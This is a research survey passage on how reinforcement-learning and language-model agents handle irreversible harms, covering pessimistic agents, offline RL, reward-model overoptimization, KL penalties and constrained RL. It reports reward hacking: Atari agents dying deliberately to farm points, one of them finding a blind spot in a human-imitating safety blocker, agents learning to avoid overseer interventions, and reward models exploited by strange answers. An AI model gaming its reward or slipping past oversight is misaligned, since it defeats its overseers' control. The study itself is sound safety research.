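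Hulme and colleagues also point to laboratory experiments in which their theory and expected utility theory make different predictions. In one, by Meder and colleagues, people made hundreds of choices between gambles that either added to their money or multiplied it, and they were more averse to risk when the gambles multiplied it. Doctor and colleagues had already criticized a preliminary version of this study for analyzing each choice as if people received the money immediately, though only the final amount counted. Multiplication may also have made people warier simply because it is harder to judge. In *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics*, Ford and Kay (2024) reply that Hulme and colleagues misinterpreted their earlier paper and that its criticism remains unanswered.

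For an artificial agent, much of this dispute is about why designers should choose a particular reward, not how the agent will behave once it has that reward. An agent rewarded for changes in log wealth stakes a quarter of its wealth whether its designers wanted long-run growth or logarithmic utility. We can't infer from the experiments on human choices which reward an AI system will learn to pursue.

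### Only what compounds

The agent limits its stake because losses slow the growth of its own wealth. This gives it no reason to protect anything else. It may even have a new reason to do damage if that reduces fluctuations, because fluctuations slow long-run growth even when they leave the expected value unchanged.

Suppose the coin toss describes a farm, where the agent gains 50% of what it plants in a good year and loses 40% in a bad one. Draining a nearby marsh would change the gain to 40% and the loss to 30%. The expected gain on the amount planted would still be 5%, so an agent that maximizes expected wealth would not pay to drain the marsh. But the growth maximizer could raise its best long-run growth from 0.6% to 1.0% a year, so it would drain the marsh if the cost were low enough. It would also plant about 42% of its wealth instead of 25%. Armstrong's agent with a production target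 had a similar reason to seek control over its surroundings. If the marsh instead steadied the harvest, for example by absorbing floods, the growth maximizer would have a reason to keep it that the expected-wealth maximizer lacked.

The possibility of total loss makes these incentives much stronger. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any constant yearly chance of losing everything gives a policy the worst possible long-run growth rate. If an undrained marsh created a one-in-a-billion yearly risk of a flood that would wipe out all of a growth maximizer's wealth, the agent would drain the marsh even if doing so reduced its growth rate almost to zero.

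## Does pessimism about the unfamiliar protect omitted variables?

The growth maximizer is careful only with its own wealth. Designers can also build a pessimistic agent, which is wary of anything unfamiliar, whether or not it knows of a particular danger. Such an agent judges each action by the worst plausible model of the world, or marks down actions that its data don't cover. Neither method follows from irreversibility. A Bayesian agent will risk ruin if the odds are good enough, and a pessimistic agent may refuse a new action even when it could easily undo it. Pessimism might give omitted variables some of the protection that ordinary optimization lacks.

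### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealized agent of the first kind. It has a large collection of world models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far. It assigns each model a probability and updates these by Bayes' rule. At every step, it does the following:

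1. It collects world models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds β. This number lies between 0 and 1 and sets how pessimistic the agent is.
2. For each plan, it finds the lowest expected reward under any of the collected models. It prefers the plan for which this worst-case value is highest.
3. It decides whether to let a mentor choose the action instead. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to its beliefs, and works out what the mentor would earn. If this beats the worst-case value of its own plan by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses. The mentor also chooses if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

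In the village, the pumping agent might consider four world models. The values below are scaled so that a steady reward of 1 has a value of 1.

| World model | Probability | Value of digging the ditch | Value of pumping gently |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ditch works as planned | 60% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| The ditch carries less water | 30% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Digging ends all reward | 9% | 0 | 0.5 |
| All reward ends now in any case | 1% | 0 | 0 |

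An agent that maximizes expected reward digs, because digging is worth 0.75 on average and gentle pumping about 0.5. With β at 0.85, the pessimistic agent needs only the first two models, so it digs as well. With β at 0.95, it has to include the third model, in which digging is worth nothing, and it pumps gently. With β at 0.995, it includes all four. Every plan then has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent defers to its mentor.

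None of these models rewards a wet marsh. The agent with β at 0.95 spares the marsh only because one of the models it takes into account links digging to a loss of reward. With only the first two models, it would dig however pessimistic it was.

### Why nobody has to define "bad"

Cohen and Hutter prove two main results. They assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the agent's models, and that actual rewards never fall below some positive minimum. The first result, which also holds for Mentee, is that the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as its mentor and its probability of deferring falls to zero. There is no bound on how long this takes.

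The second result concerns events that have never happened, such as the marsh drying out. For any such event, if β is close enough to 1, then with high probability the agent will never cause its first occurrence. The proof relies on an imaginary world.

1. For any such event, consider a world that is exactly like the real one until the event happens and gives zero reward forever afterward. The agent's collection contains this punishing world, provided that a program can recognize the event within certain limits on time and memory.
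2. As with the punishing world in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, no evidence can lower this world's probability relative to the true one's until the event happens.
3. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the punishing world among its collected models. Any action that would cause the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or defers.

If the agent initially gives the punishing world a probability of w, the guarantee holds for its whole lifetime with probability at least

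1 − (1 − β)/w

For example, if w is 0.001 and β is 0.99999, the agent has at most a 1% chance of ever causing the event first. If β is only 0.999, the formula gives no guarantee.

Designers don't have to name the events they fear, because the collection contains a punishing world for every event, harmful or not, that a program can recognize within the limits. Leike and Hutter's punishing world needed a high probability to control the agent, but a pessimistic agent gives such a world full weight once it is plausible enough to be included in the agent's list.

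Pessimism about the unfamiliar protects variables omitted from the reward. If no mentor has ever drained the marsh, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't drain it either, even if its reward counts only water.

### Precedents, good and bad

Every day is unprecedented in some respect. The agent may never have pumped on this date in this weather, and if it avoided everything unprecedented, it could do nothing on its own. The choice of β determines which precedents count. If the agent's prior favors simple models, a world that punishes an event requiring a long description has a tiny probability and stays off the list. So the agent is most reliable about events that are simple to describe in terms of its own actions and observations. "The water level reaches zero" is simple to describe if the marsh has a gauge, but without one the agent may need a whole model of the groundwater to recognize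 the same event.

Under the guarantee, bad precedents count the same as good ones. If the mentor once drained a marsh to meet demand in a dry summer, draining a marsh is no longer unprecedented, so the guarantee doesn't rule it out. The agent will also avoid beneficial actions that have no precedent. If only an untried method could save a marsh dying of some other cause, the agent would let the marsh die or wait for the mentor to act.

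The second result also has a loophole, because it doesn't cover unprecedented events that happen while the mentor is choosing. In an example by Cohen and Hutter, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time. An outside observer will therefore eventually be 99% sure that the choices don't come from a fair coin, an unprecedented event that would probably never happen if the mentor made all the choices. A very pessimistic agent brings the observer close to that certainty and then avoids choosing the last head itself, but at some point the mentor takes a turn and the coin lands heads.

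The same could happen to a marsh. If hard pumping lowers the water a little and the mentor sometimes pumps hard, the agent can pump hard more often until the marsh is almost dry. The agent then defers to the mentor, who dries out the marsh with an ordinary day's work.

The agent's calculation is tractable only for very simple collections of models, and Cohen and Hutter offer the agent as a guide to approximations. They also mention experiments from 2003 in which Chris Gaskett found that extreme worst-case planning did more harm than good. They argue only informally that a pessimistic agent would substantially outperform a human mentor. They expect an agent that is 99% pessimistic to exploit any pattern that is at least 99% likely to be real, and they think people miss many such patterns.

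### Learning from a fixed set of records

A more practical kind of pessimism comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed set of records. Each record contains a state, an action, the reward and the next state. Without pessimism, the agent might greatly overestimate the value of an action that the records don't contain, and it couldn't correct the error by trying the action. Offline algorithms therefore discourage actions that lead away from the data. Some subtract a penalty that shrinks as the number of similar records grows, and others keep the agent close to the behavior in the records.

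Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that agents trained this way often behave well even if every reward in the records is wrong. To explain this, they prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximizing the recorded reward without leaving the states and actions in the data. They call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct. It involves looking ahead, because an action in the data can still lead to a state from which every continuation is unfamiliar.

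Staying within the data is useful only if the data have what Li and colleagues call a positive bias, which means that every policy that stays within the data and does well by the recorded reward also does well by the true reward. Their main theorem is that if the algorithm is pessimistic enough, the data have a positive bias, and the data cover what the best policy would do, then the agent will perform close to the best policy by the true reward. It will also have only a small chance of ever leaving the states in the data.

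One example is a small grid world where the true reward is 1 for reaching a key and −1 for touching lava. Recordings stopped whenever the agent touched lava, but an agent that reached the key could stay there forever, so the longest recordings ended at the key. A pessimistic learner treats whatever follows the end of a recording as unfamiliar and avoids it. It therefore headed for the key whether its rewards were all zero, random or the negative of the true ones. An agent that copied the most common actions failed.

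### Good scores from wrong rewards

Li and colleagues then trained about 16,000 offline agents on standard benchmarks. In three of the tasks, a simulated body (a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker or a "half-cheetah") has to move forward as fast as possible. The table shows the true-reward scores of agents trained with ATAC, one of the more pessimistic algorithms. A score of 0 corresponds roughly to random behavior and 100 to an expert.

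| Data | Average score in the data | Trained on true reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium skill | 44 | 85 | 94 | 92 | 92 |
| Walker, medium skill | 62 | 87 | 77 | 77 | 73 |
| Hopper, many different policies | 15 | 102 | 66 | 77 | 48 |
| Half-cheetah, medium and expert mixed | 64 | 92 | 46 | 45 | 41 |
| Half-cheetah, expert only | 88 | 94 | 92 | 92 | 93 |

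The first row is the most surprising. The true reward is higher when the hopper stays up and moves forward, so the negated reward penalizes both. The agent trained on the negated reward still stayed up for an average of 998 of 1,000 steps, compared with 457 in the data. The recordings ended whenever the hopper fell, so the longer ones showed better hopping, and staying within the data meant not falling.

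In the third row, the records came from many different policies, so the agent could stay within them in many ways and needed the reward to tell good ways from bad. Half-cheetah recordings all last 1,000 steps, so their length does not indicate quality. When those records mixed medium and expert behavior, the wrong rewards led the agent to the worse part of the mixture. When the records contained only expert behavior, the reward hardly mattered because there was no worse part.

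Two features of the experiment helped the agents. For training with the wrong rewards, the researchers deleted the final step of each fall from the hopper and walker data. Otherwise, an agent could have fallen over while staying within the data. They also tried up to four levels of pessimism for each dataset and reward and kept the one with the best true score, so the true reward had some influence on agents that never saw it in training. The results also depend on the algorithm. CQL, another popular offline method, scored 81 on the medium-skill walker data with the true reward and between 1 and 15 with the wrong ones.

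Li and colleagues contrast this with online learning, where the agent gathers its own experience. An online agent with the negated reward could learn to end the punishment by falling over at once. Its reward has to rank policies correctly everywhere it might explore, while an offline agent's reward only has to rank correctly the policies that stay within the data. The contrast rests on theory and earlier work on faulty rewards, since all the agents in the experiments learned offline.

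### What the records have to contain

Falling over lowers the hopper's true reward, so these scores don't directly test what happens to a variable that a correct reward omits. Another experiment by Li and colleagues tests this more directly. In 16 simulated driving and navigation tasks, an agent earns reward for its task and incurs a separate cost for unsafe behavior. The researchers deleted every recorded step that had a cost, then trained agents on reward alone. The agents' objective therefore omitted safety, but their data contained only safe steps.

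With ATAC, the safety cost stayed within the benchmark's limit in about half the tasks. In the four tasks that involve driving in circles, it was roughly three to six times the limit. Algorithms designed for safety, which are given the limit, did better on those four tasks but still exceeded it in three of them. Filtering the data can therefore protect an omitted variable, but not reliably. Someone also had to label the unsafe steps first, which is possible only for harms people have already thought of.

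In the village well example, whether pessimism protects the marsh depends on the data's coverage. Suppose an offline agent learns to pump from the records of other villages, none of which ever dug a ditch. A sufficiently pessimistic agent won't dig one. But if the agent only subtracts a fixed penalty for unfamiliar actions, and it correctly guesses what a ditch would do, it will dig unless the penalty exceeds 98. That is the amount by which digging beats gentle pumping at a discount factor of 0.99. And if even a few villages drained their marshes and then pumped hard, digging is familiar, and an agent maximizing the water count will favor it. More varied data, which researchers usually want, would therefore remove the marsh's protection.

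The records must also include the marsh's condition, as they must for an agent that imitates a mentor. Suppose a day of pumping lowers the marsh's water level by 1 cm and a day of rest raises it by 2 cm. The villagers pump until the water falls to 30 cm, then rest until it returns to 40 cm.

| What the records include | What the offline agent does | Water in the marsh |
|---|---|---|
| Pumping and the marsh's level | pumps down to 30 cm, then alternates one day of rest with two of pumping | stays between 30 and 32 cm |
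| Pumping only | pumps every day | gone after 40 days |

In the first row, pumping at 30 cm never appears in the records, so the agent avoids it. In the second row, the agent can't distinguish a day at 30 cm from a day at 40 cm, so pumping looks equally familiar on both. It never rests because resting earns nothing. The villagers' actions reflect their care for the marsh, but the agent can't see the reason for it.

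Even in the first row, the agent doesn't treat the marsh as the villagers did. Because it values water now more than water later, it pauses pumping as late and as briefly as the data allow, which keeps the marsh near the lowest level on record. Pessimism replaces the physical limit in Russell's claim with the most extreme value in the data. If the records contain one bad drought in which the villagers pumped the marsh down to 5 cm, the agent may keep it near 5 cm permanently.

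Staying near familiar states protects an omitted variable only if the data record that variable, or something that reliably tracks it, and its values in the data are already acceptable. Li and colleagues note, for example, that an agent with a survival instinct can inherit racial or gender bias from its data, and that changing the rewards won't easily correct it. A side-effect penalty, by contrast, discourages changes to the world, including familiar ones.

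### Pessimism about learned rewards

Developers of language models face a similar problem. They often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then select or train for answers that it scores highly. Goodhart's law applies here too, since the score can keep rising while the answers get worse. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this overoptimization. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

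Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested a pessimistic remedy. Their starting point was best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. With a larger N, the choice includes more strange answers that the reward model overrates. The remedy is to choose the answer with the highest value of

r(x, y) − λα(x, y)

Here r is the reward model's score for answer y to question x, α measures how unfamiliar the answer is, and λ sets the strength of the pessimism. To measure unfamiliarity, the researchers trained a second network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal activity. Its prediction error is high for answers unlike those it has seen. Many exploring agents use the same error as a curiosity bonus, but here it is a penalty.

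The researchers used a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and trained the second network only on answers to questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of questions the system got right when it chose from 512 candidate answers.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with pessimism | Familiarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
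| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

Pessimism reduced overoptimization on every test. On the two tests that the second network hadn't trained for, ignoring the reward model completely and choosing the most familiar answer worked best. As with the hopper that learned from zero rewards, this probably worked because a typical answer to these questions is more likely to be right than a strange one that scores well. But if the model's typical answers shared a mistake, choosing the most familiar one would preserve it.

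Too much pessimism can rule out good answers and policies. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) tests a method that keeps the whole distribution of chosen answers close to the model's usual ones. Yu and colleagues consider this overly conservative because it also blocks unusual answers that are better. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead makes the reward model pessimistic, by training it to give low scores to answers that a policy picked for their high scores, while still matching people's recorded preferences. If the reward model is too pessimistic, it underrates good policies, and training then excludes them.

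Another option is to combine several reward models, so that one can correct another's errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that good ensembles reduce reward hacking, but also that it persists if the models share errors. An omitted variable is a shared error. If the people who rated the answers never saw how an answer affected anyone outside the conversation, every reward model trained on their ratings leaves that effect out. The models will then agree with one another, which gives a pessimistic agent no reason to be cautious.

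### When something new happens

Developers also commonly keep a language model near familiar behavior by penalizing it for drifting from a base model that has learned to imitate people. The penalty is usually the KL divergence, which measures how much evidence the trained model's actions would give, on average, that they came from it rather than the base model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty restrains an advanced agent very little in new situations if the base model is an ideal Bayesian imitator.

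The difficulty is that a Bayesian imitator must keep giving some weight to every rule that fits its data. Before any hailstorm, the rule "act like these people until the first hailstorm, then do whatever maximizes reward" fits the data as well as "act like these people" does. The imitator gives the hailstorm rule less weight because it takes more code to write down. If the extra code is 1,000 bits long, an agent that follows the rule incurs a total penalty of at most about 1,000 bits, however long it goes on maximizing reward. Over a million steps, that averages at most about a thousandth of a bit per step.

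More training data barely helps. It can eliminate rules that depend on events already in the data, but simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems as a reason to keep an agent from getting near-maximal reward, but after the hailstorm the penalty no longer prevents that.

The theorem is about ideal imitators and very capable agents. Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with a penalty for departing from the base model, Mixtral-8x7B. They found that the base model tended not to rule out simple behavior and that the trained agent exploited this, with results they describe as bad but not catastrophic. They propose a base policy that is pessimistic about its own knowledge. It asks for help in situations where the Bayesian imitator would guess what a person might do, such as after the first hailstorm.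 The ideal version of this policy, like the pessimistic agent of 2020, is impossible to compute in practice, and Cohen and colleagues write that they lack the tools to test it.

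## What do trained agents do when their own mistakes cannot be undone?

Designers make agents pessimistic by building caution into the algorithm. *AGI is likely to be cautious* predicts that caution can also arise without this, through training that punishes boldness or, in a sufficiently advanced agent, through reasoning alone. Many experiments test the prediction about training, since failure in them ends the agent's run or lowers its reward, but few test the one about reasoning. In many of the studies where agents behaved carefully, the designers had added a penalty or constraint to make them do so.

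### Learning from many deaths

An agent that learns by plain trial and error doesn't avoid a fatal action until it has tried that action, or a similar one, and lost reward. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) note in *Trial without Error* that researchers let Atari agents die millions of times while learning a game. This is possible only because the game restarts after each death. Death is permanent within an episode, but training continues in the next one, so an agent can learn a careful policy by making many fatal mistakes.

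Even then, the agent may not stay careful. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) designed a game called Adventure Seeker to show this in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. The player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right and moves left or right each turn by about a hundredth of the hill's width. The reward increases with height, but a player who goes past the top falls off and the episode ends. To play well, the player only has to turn back near the top.

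A deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network trained to estimate the value of each action, quickly learned to avoid the edge. With more training, it ended up always moving right, which takes a player from the middle of the hill over the edge in about 50 turns. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, a perfect policy never drops the pole, but the DQN settled into a constant rate of failures.

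Lipton and colleagues attribute these relapses to forgetting. A DQN often trains on a store of its recent experience. If the store holds the last million steps, it contains no falls once the agent has gone a million steps without one. Further training can then change the network's estimates near the edge, with no examples of falls to correct them. Keeping all past experience doesn't solve the problem, because falls become a shrinking share of the data. A huge penalty for falling doesn't solve it either, because the agent stops training on the examples that carried it.

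Saunders and colleagues found the same problem in the video game Pong. They defined a catastrophe as the agent's paddle going near the bottom of the screen, and penalized it by more than the agent could earn in an episode. The agent learned to avoid the area most of the time but never stopped going there completely. To find out why, they measured how often a trained agent tried to cause the catastrophe while a separate system blocked its attempts.

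| How the agent picks its actions | Attempts per episode while still learning | Attempts per episode with learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, using its policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Only switching off learning reduced the agent's attempts at catastrophic actions. Always picking the most probable action did not, so random choice was not the main cause. While the agent was learning, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3, even after it had mastered the game.

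Lipton and colleagues proposed a remedy called "intrinsic fear", in which a second network predicts the probability of a catastrophe within the next few steps. This network trains on separate stores of safe and dangerous states, so the dangerous examples never disappear. The agent loses reward in proportion to the predicted probability. In Adventure Seeker, with a warning range of 5 steps, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, a 5-step warning sometimes came too late to keep the pole from falling, so the researchers used 20 steps.

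The method also raised scores in three Atari games, but in one of them, Seaquest, the agent died about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues suggest it may have found a way to trade lives for points. Penalties in general have this weakness, because an agent will accept one if it gains enough in return.

### When ending the episode pays

After an episode ends, the agent receives no more reward, and many algorithms treat this as a reward of zero forever. Ending the episode is therefore worse than continuing to receive positive rewards, but better than continuing to receive negative ones. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves that an ideal agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are never negative, and seeks death if they are always negative.

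Discounting also affects this choice. Suppose a robot can either carry on forever or end the episode now. In the first case below, it loses 1 per step and can end the episode by crashing, for a penalty of 50. In the second, it gains 1 per step and can end the episode by finishing its job, for a bonus of 50.

| Case | Value of carrying on, γ = 0.9 | Choice | Value of carrying on, γ = 0.99 | Choice |
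|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses 1 per step; crashing costs 50 | −10 | carries on | −100 | crashes |
| Gains 1 per step; finishing earns 50 | 10 | finishes | 100 | never finishes |

The more patient robot destroys itself in one case and never finishes its work in the other. Patience made the delivery robot avoid the crowd because it expected to earn more if it survived.

Some trained agents are biased toward prolonging an episode, and others toward ending it. In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) tested imitation learners in two tiny environments. The agent could move back and forth between two states until time ran out, or move to a third state that ended the episode. Every step earned +1 in one environment and −1 in the other. Two implementations of GAIL, an imitation learning method, prolonged the episode in both environments. They matched the expert when rewards were positive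 and did worse than random when rewards were negative. A third implementation had the opposite bias. An agent can therefore appear to value survival because of how its training code was written. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) traces the problem to the zero reward that such methods implicitly assign to final states, and proposes learning a reward for those states instead.

Ending an episode can also produce unwanted caution. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert could stop an agent that was about to go wrong. When a stop counted as the end of the episode, the agent learned to avoid interventions above all else and its success rate collapsed. This happened even when the researchers set the reward for fine-tuning to zero everywhere. They solved this by treating a stop as an interruption, so the agent's estimates still included the value of what would have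 come next.

A robot arm in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), which had to reach a goal among pillars, went wrong in the other direction. In preliminary runs where a collision ended the episode, a version trained without the paper's added safety term ended up colliding every time. The paper treats this as a failure to learn. But the reward also penalized the arm for distance and time at every step, so colliding may have been the way to end the episode with the smallest total penalty.

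The same incentives affect current generative models. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to repair its own images over several rounds and to declare when an image is finished, which ends the process. When the model was penalized only for wrongly declaring an image finished, its final accuracy was 82%. Adding a bonus for correct declarations and a penalty for editing images that were already correct made stopping worthwhile whenever the model was at least 50% confident that the image was correct. The model then declared 112 faulty images finished, and its accuracy fell to 79%.

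In the Atari game Road Runner, agents learn to die on purpose, because dying at the right moment lets them repeat part of Level 1, where they can earn more points than on the harder Level 2. Saunders and colleagues tried to prevent this with a network that imitated a human overseer and blocked fatal actions. After 16 million frames, the agent found a spot in the top right corner of the screen where the network failed to detect the danger, and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. Correcting mistakes in the network's training data then reduced deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without any oversight. Better foresight alone wouldn't stop an agent from dying on purpose, since dying increases its reward.

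### Undoing mistakes and asking for help

When a physical robot fails, a person has to pick it up or repair it. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) reduces this work by training two policies together. A forward policy attempts the task, and a reset policy tries to return to the starting state. Before each forward action, the algorithm estimates how likely the reset policy is to get back afterwards. If the estimate is too low, the algorithm cancels the action and the reset policy takes over. This resembles Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that an agent be able to return home, but here the agent learns from experience what it can undo.

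In one grid world, two goals gave the same task reward, but the agent could leave only one of them. The reset policy kept the agent out of the one it couldn't leave. Since the rewards were equal, this preference came entirely from the designers' requirement that the agent be able to return.

Eysenbach and colleagues also tested the method on simulated robots. In one task, an arm pushes a puck that it can knock out of reach. In two others, a running robot can fall off a cliff. They compared the method with ordinary training, in which someone resets the environment after every episode.

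- In the puck task, the method reached the same final reward with half as many manual resets, though it learned somewhat more slowly.
- For the "cheetah" robot on the cliff, it needed about a tenth as many manual resets and earned substantially more reward, probably because the agent wasted less time stuck at the bottom.
- In a grid world, a stricter threshold for canceling actions reduced manual resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task.

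But too much caution prevented learning. The researchers used several networks to estimate the chance of getting back. When a single low estimate was enough to cancel an action, agents with a strict threshold failed to solve the grid world. Eysenbach and colleagues also acknowledge that the method still requires some failures, because the agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one and needed a manual reset.

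In *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022), the agent decides when it needs a person. The method, PAINT, trains a network to predict whether the agent can still get back from a state. The agent asks for a reset when the network predicts that it is stuck, so the request usually comes after the mistake. PAINT also penalizes any action that leads to an irreversible state, valuing it as if every later step earned less than the environment's lowest reward.

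The network needs a small number of examples labeled by people. States are reversible before a point of no return and irreversible after it, so a person can find the point by checking the middle of the record, then the middle of the half that contains it, and so on. This takes about 17 checks for a record of 100,000 steps.

| Task | Irreversible mistake | Resets by a person | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
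| Maze | falling into a trench | every 500 steps | 3,260 |
| Tidying a table | dropping a mug out of reach | 80 | 1,021 |
| Inserting a peg | dropping the peg off the table | 124 | 2,083 |
| Running at a set speed | flipping onto its back | about 750 | 8,748 |

In the maze, the safety methods used for comparison needed 200,000 labels, one for each step. In the table and peg tasks, PAINT needed far fewer resets than Leave No Trace. Another method, MEDAL, used only 10 resets but made no real progress, because it had no way to request help when the agent got stuck.

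PAINT's network also classified large parts of the maze as irreversible when they weren't. This helped the agent, which had no need to go there, but it could hurt performance in a task where the best route passes through unfamiliar areas.

### The price of constraints

Designers can also set a limit on harm instead of choosing a penalty. In constrained reinforcement learning, the environment gives a cost c as well as a reward r, and the agent solves

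maximize E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

A common method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, raising λ while the cost exceeds the limit d and lowering λ when the cost is below it. In effect, the algorithm searches for the smallest penalty that keeps the agent within the limit.

Safety Gymnasium is a set of simulated tasks widely used to test such methods. Agents incur costs for touching or moving hazards, leaving safe regions, or breaking a speed limit (*SB-TRPO*, 2025). *OmniSafe* (2023), a software library for this research, reports results for ordinary agents in the speed tasks, where the target cost is 25. The table shows those trained with TRPO, a standard algorithm that ignores the limit.

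| Robot | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6,027 | 933 |
| Half-cheetah | 6,491 | 734 |
| Hopper | 2,047 | 448 |
| Humanoid | 8,681 | 718 |

These costs are 18 to 37 times the target. But speeding doesn't reduce the agents' reward, so the results aren't evidence that the agents are careless with their own future.

Agents trained with constraints violate them much less, but the amount of reward they give up varies. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats violations as threats to the agent's survival. On eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, its agents had substantially fewer violations than an unconstrained agent and still achieved competitive reward. The more conservative of its two algorithms tended to get less reward than the other.

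*CAPSULE* (2026) shows that the trade-off between safety and reward depends on the task. With the hopper robot, the new method had the fewest violations of any method tested, while TRPO-Lag earned more reward because it broke the constraints most often. With the walker, unsafe behavior often ended the episode early, so safety and reward were partly aligned. There the new method cut violations drastically and still earned competitive rewards. In a third environment, agents could earn high rewards while breaking the constraint many times, and violations rose for every algorithm.

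A limit on expected cost also allows rare catastrophes. If a catastrophe has a cost of 1,000 and the limit is 25, an agent can cause one in 2.5% of episodes and still comply. A limit of zero would rule this out in theory, but *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that common constrained methods still had a few violations with that limit in Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety Gymnasium.

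### Unfamiliar patients

An agent that obeys a constraint during training may have learned behavior that is safe only in that environment. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested this with simulated diabetes patients. The agent recommended insulin doses and meals. Patients differed in how they absorbed and responded to insulin, and the agent couldn't observe these differences directly.

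The researchers trained agents on all 72 combinations of eight constrained algorithms, three types of diabetes treatment and three age groups. Policies that met the safety constraints on the training patients frequently violated them on new patients, across algorithms, treatments and ages. The agents had learned which doses were safe for the training patients but had not learned to be more careful with patients who responded differently.

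Kwon and colleagues restored much of the lost safety with a "shield", a separate program that checks the agent's recommendations. The shield uses a few earlier measurements to adapt a model of blood sugar to each patient. It then predicts the effect of each of the agent's preferred actions and discourages those likely to push blood sugar outside the safe range. If blood sugar is already below 60 mg/dL, the shield blocks insulin and recommends sugar. For two of the stronger algorithms, the shield increased the time patients spent in the healthy range by 13–14%.

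The shield can predict harm to patients it wasn't trained on, which the trained policies didn't do reliably. But its thresholds came from doctors' knowledge of dangerous blood sugar levels, and the researchers decided that it should check every action. They also had to switch off its predictions when blood sugar was between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small measurement errors in that range made it overcorrect repeatedly.

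*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) first trains an agent in several simulated environments, where failure is harmless. The agent then acts cautiously in an unfamiliar environment where mistakes matter, updating its predictions as it goes. If the simulations contain the relevant dangers, the agent can learn about them with fewer real accidents.

### Foreseeing a failure

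The reply to Russell depends on agents that can recognize a point of no return before reaching it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) call a state irrecoverable if failure hasn't happened yet but can no longer be avoided, as when a car is too close to a pedestrian and moving too fast to stop. Engineers specify which states count as failures, such as a collision, but the agent has to work out which states are irrecoverable. It does this by learning a model of the world and using it to predict the next few steps.

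The agent receives a reward of −C forever after a failure. If every irrecoverable state leads to failure within H steps, and rewards lie between r_min and r_max, an optimal agent with a correct model avoids all these states when

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, the penalty C has to exceed about 0.11 if failure comes within 10 steps, 1.7 if it comes within 100, and about 23,000 if it comes within 1,000. A penalty that prevents crashes may therefore not prevent damage that appears much later.

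Thomas and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots: a hopper, a half-cheetah, an ant and a humanoid. An episode ended when the robot fell over or, for the half-cheetah, when its head touched the ground. They removed the usual bonus for staying upright so that the task reward wouldn't include safety. Compared with four safety methods that don't learn a model of the world, their agent earned similar or better reward with far fewer failures. A version with the penalty C set to zero learned about as quickly but failed more often, even though it could also predict what would happen and lost all future reward when it fell.

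In the theory, the agent judges each action by the worst outcome possible under its model. In practice, this made the agent so conservative that it explored poorly, so the implementation used the average prediction instead.

Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, went further and trained agents without a single failure. A barrier certificate is a function h that assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions:

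1. h is at least zero at the starting state.
2. h is below zero at every unsafe state.
3. If h is at least zero now, it will also be at least zero at the next step under the agent's policy.

The agent starts where h is at least zero and can never move to a state where h is negative, so it never reaches an unsafe state. Since the agent doesn't know the true dynamics, the third condition has to hold for every next state that is plausible under its model. The agent explores only inside the certified region. The data it collects there improve the model, which lets the algorithm certify a larger region.

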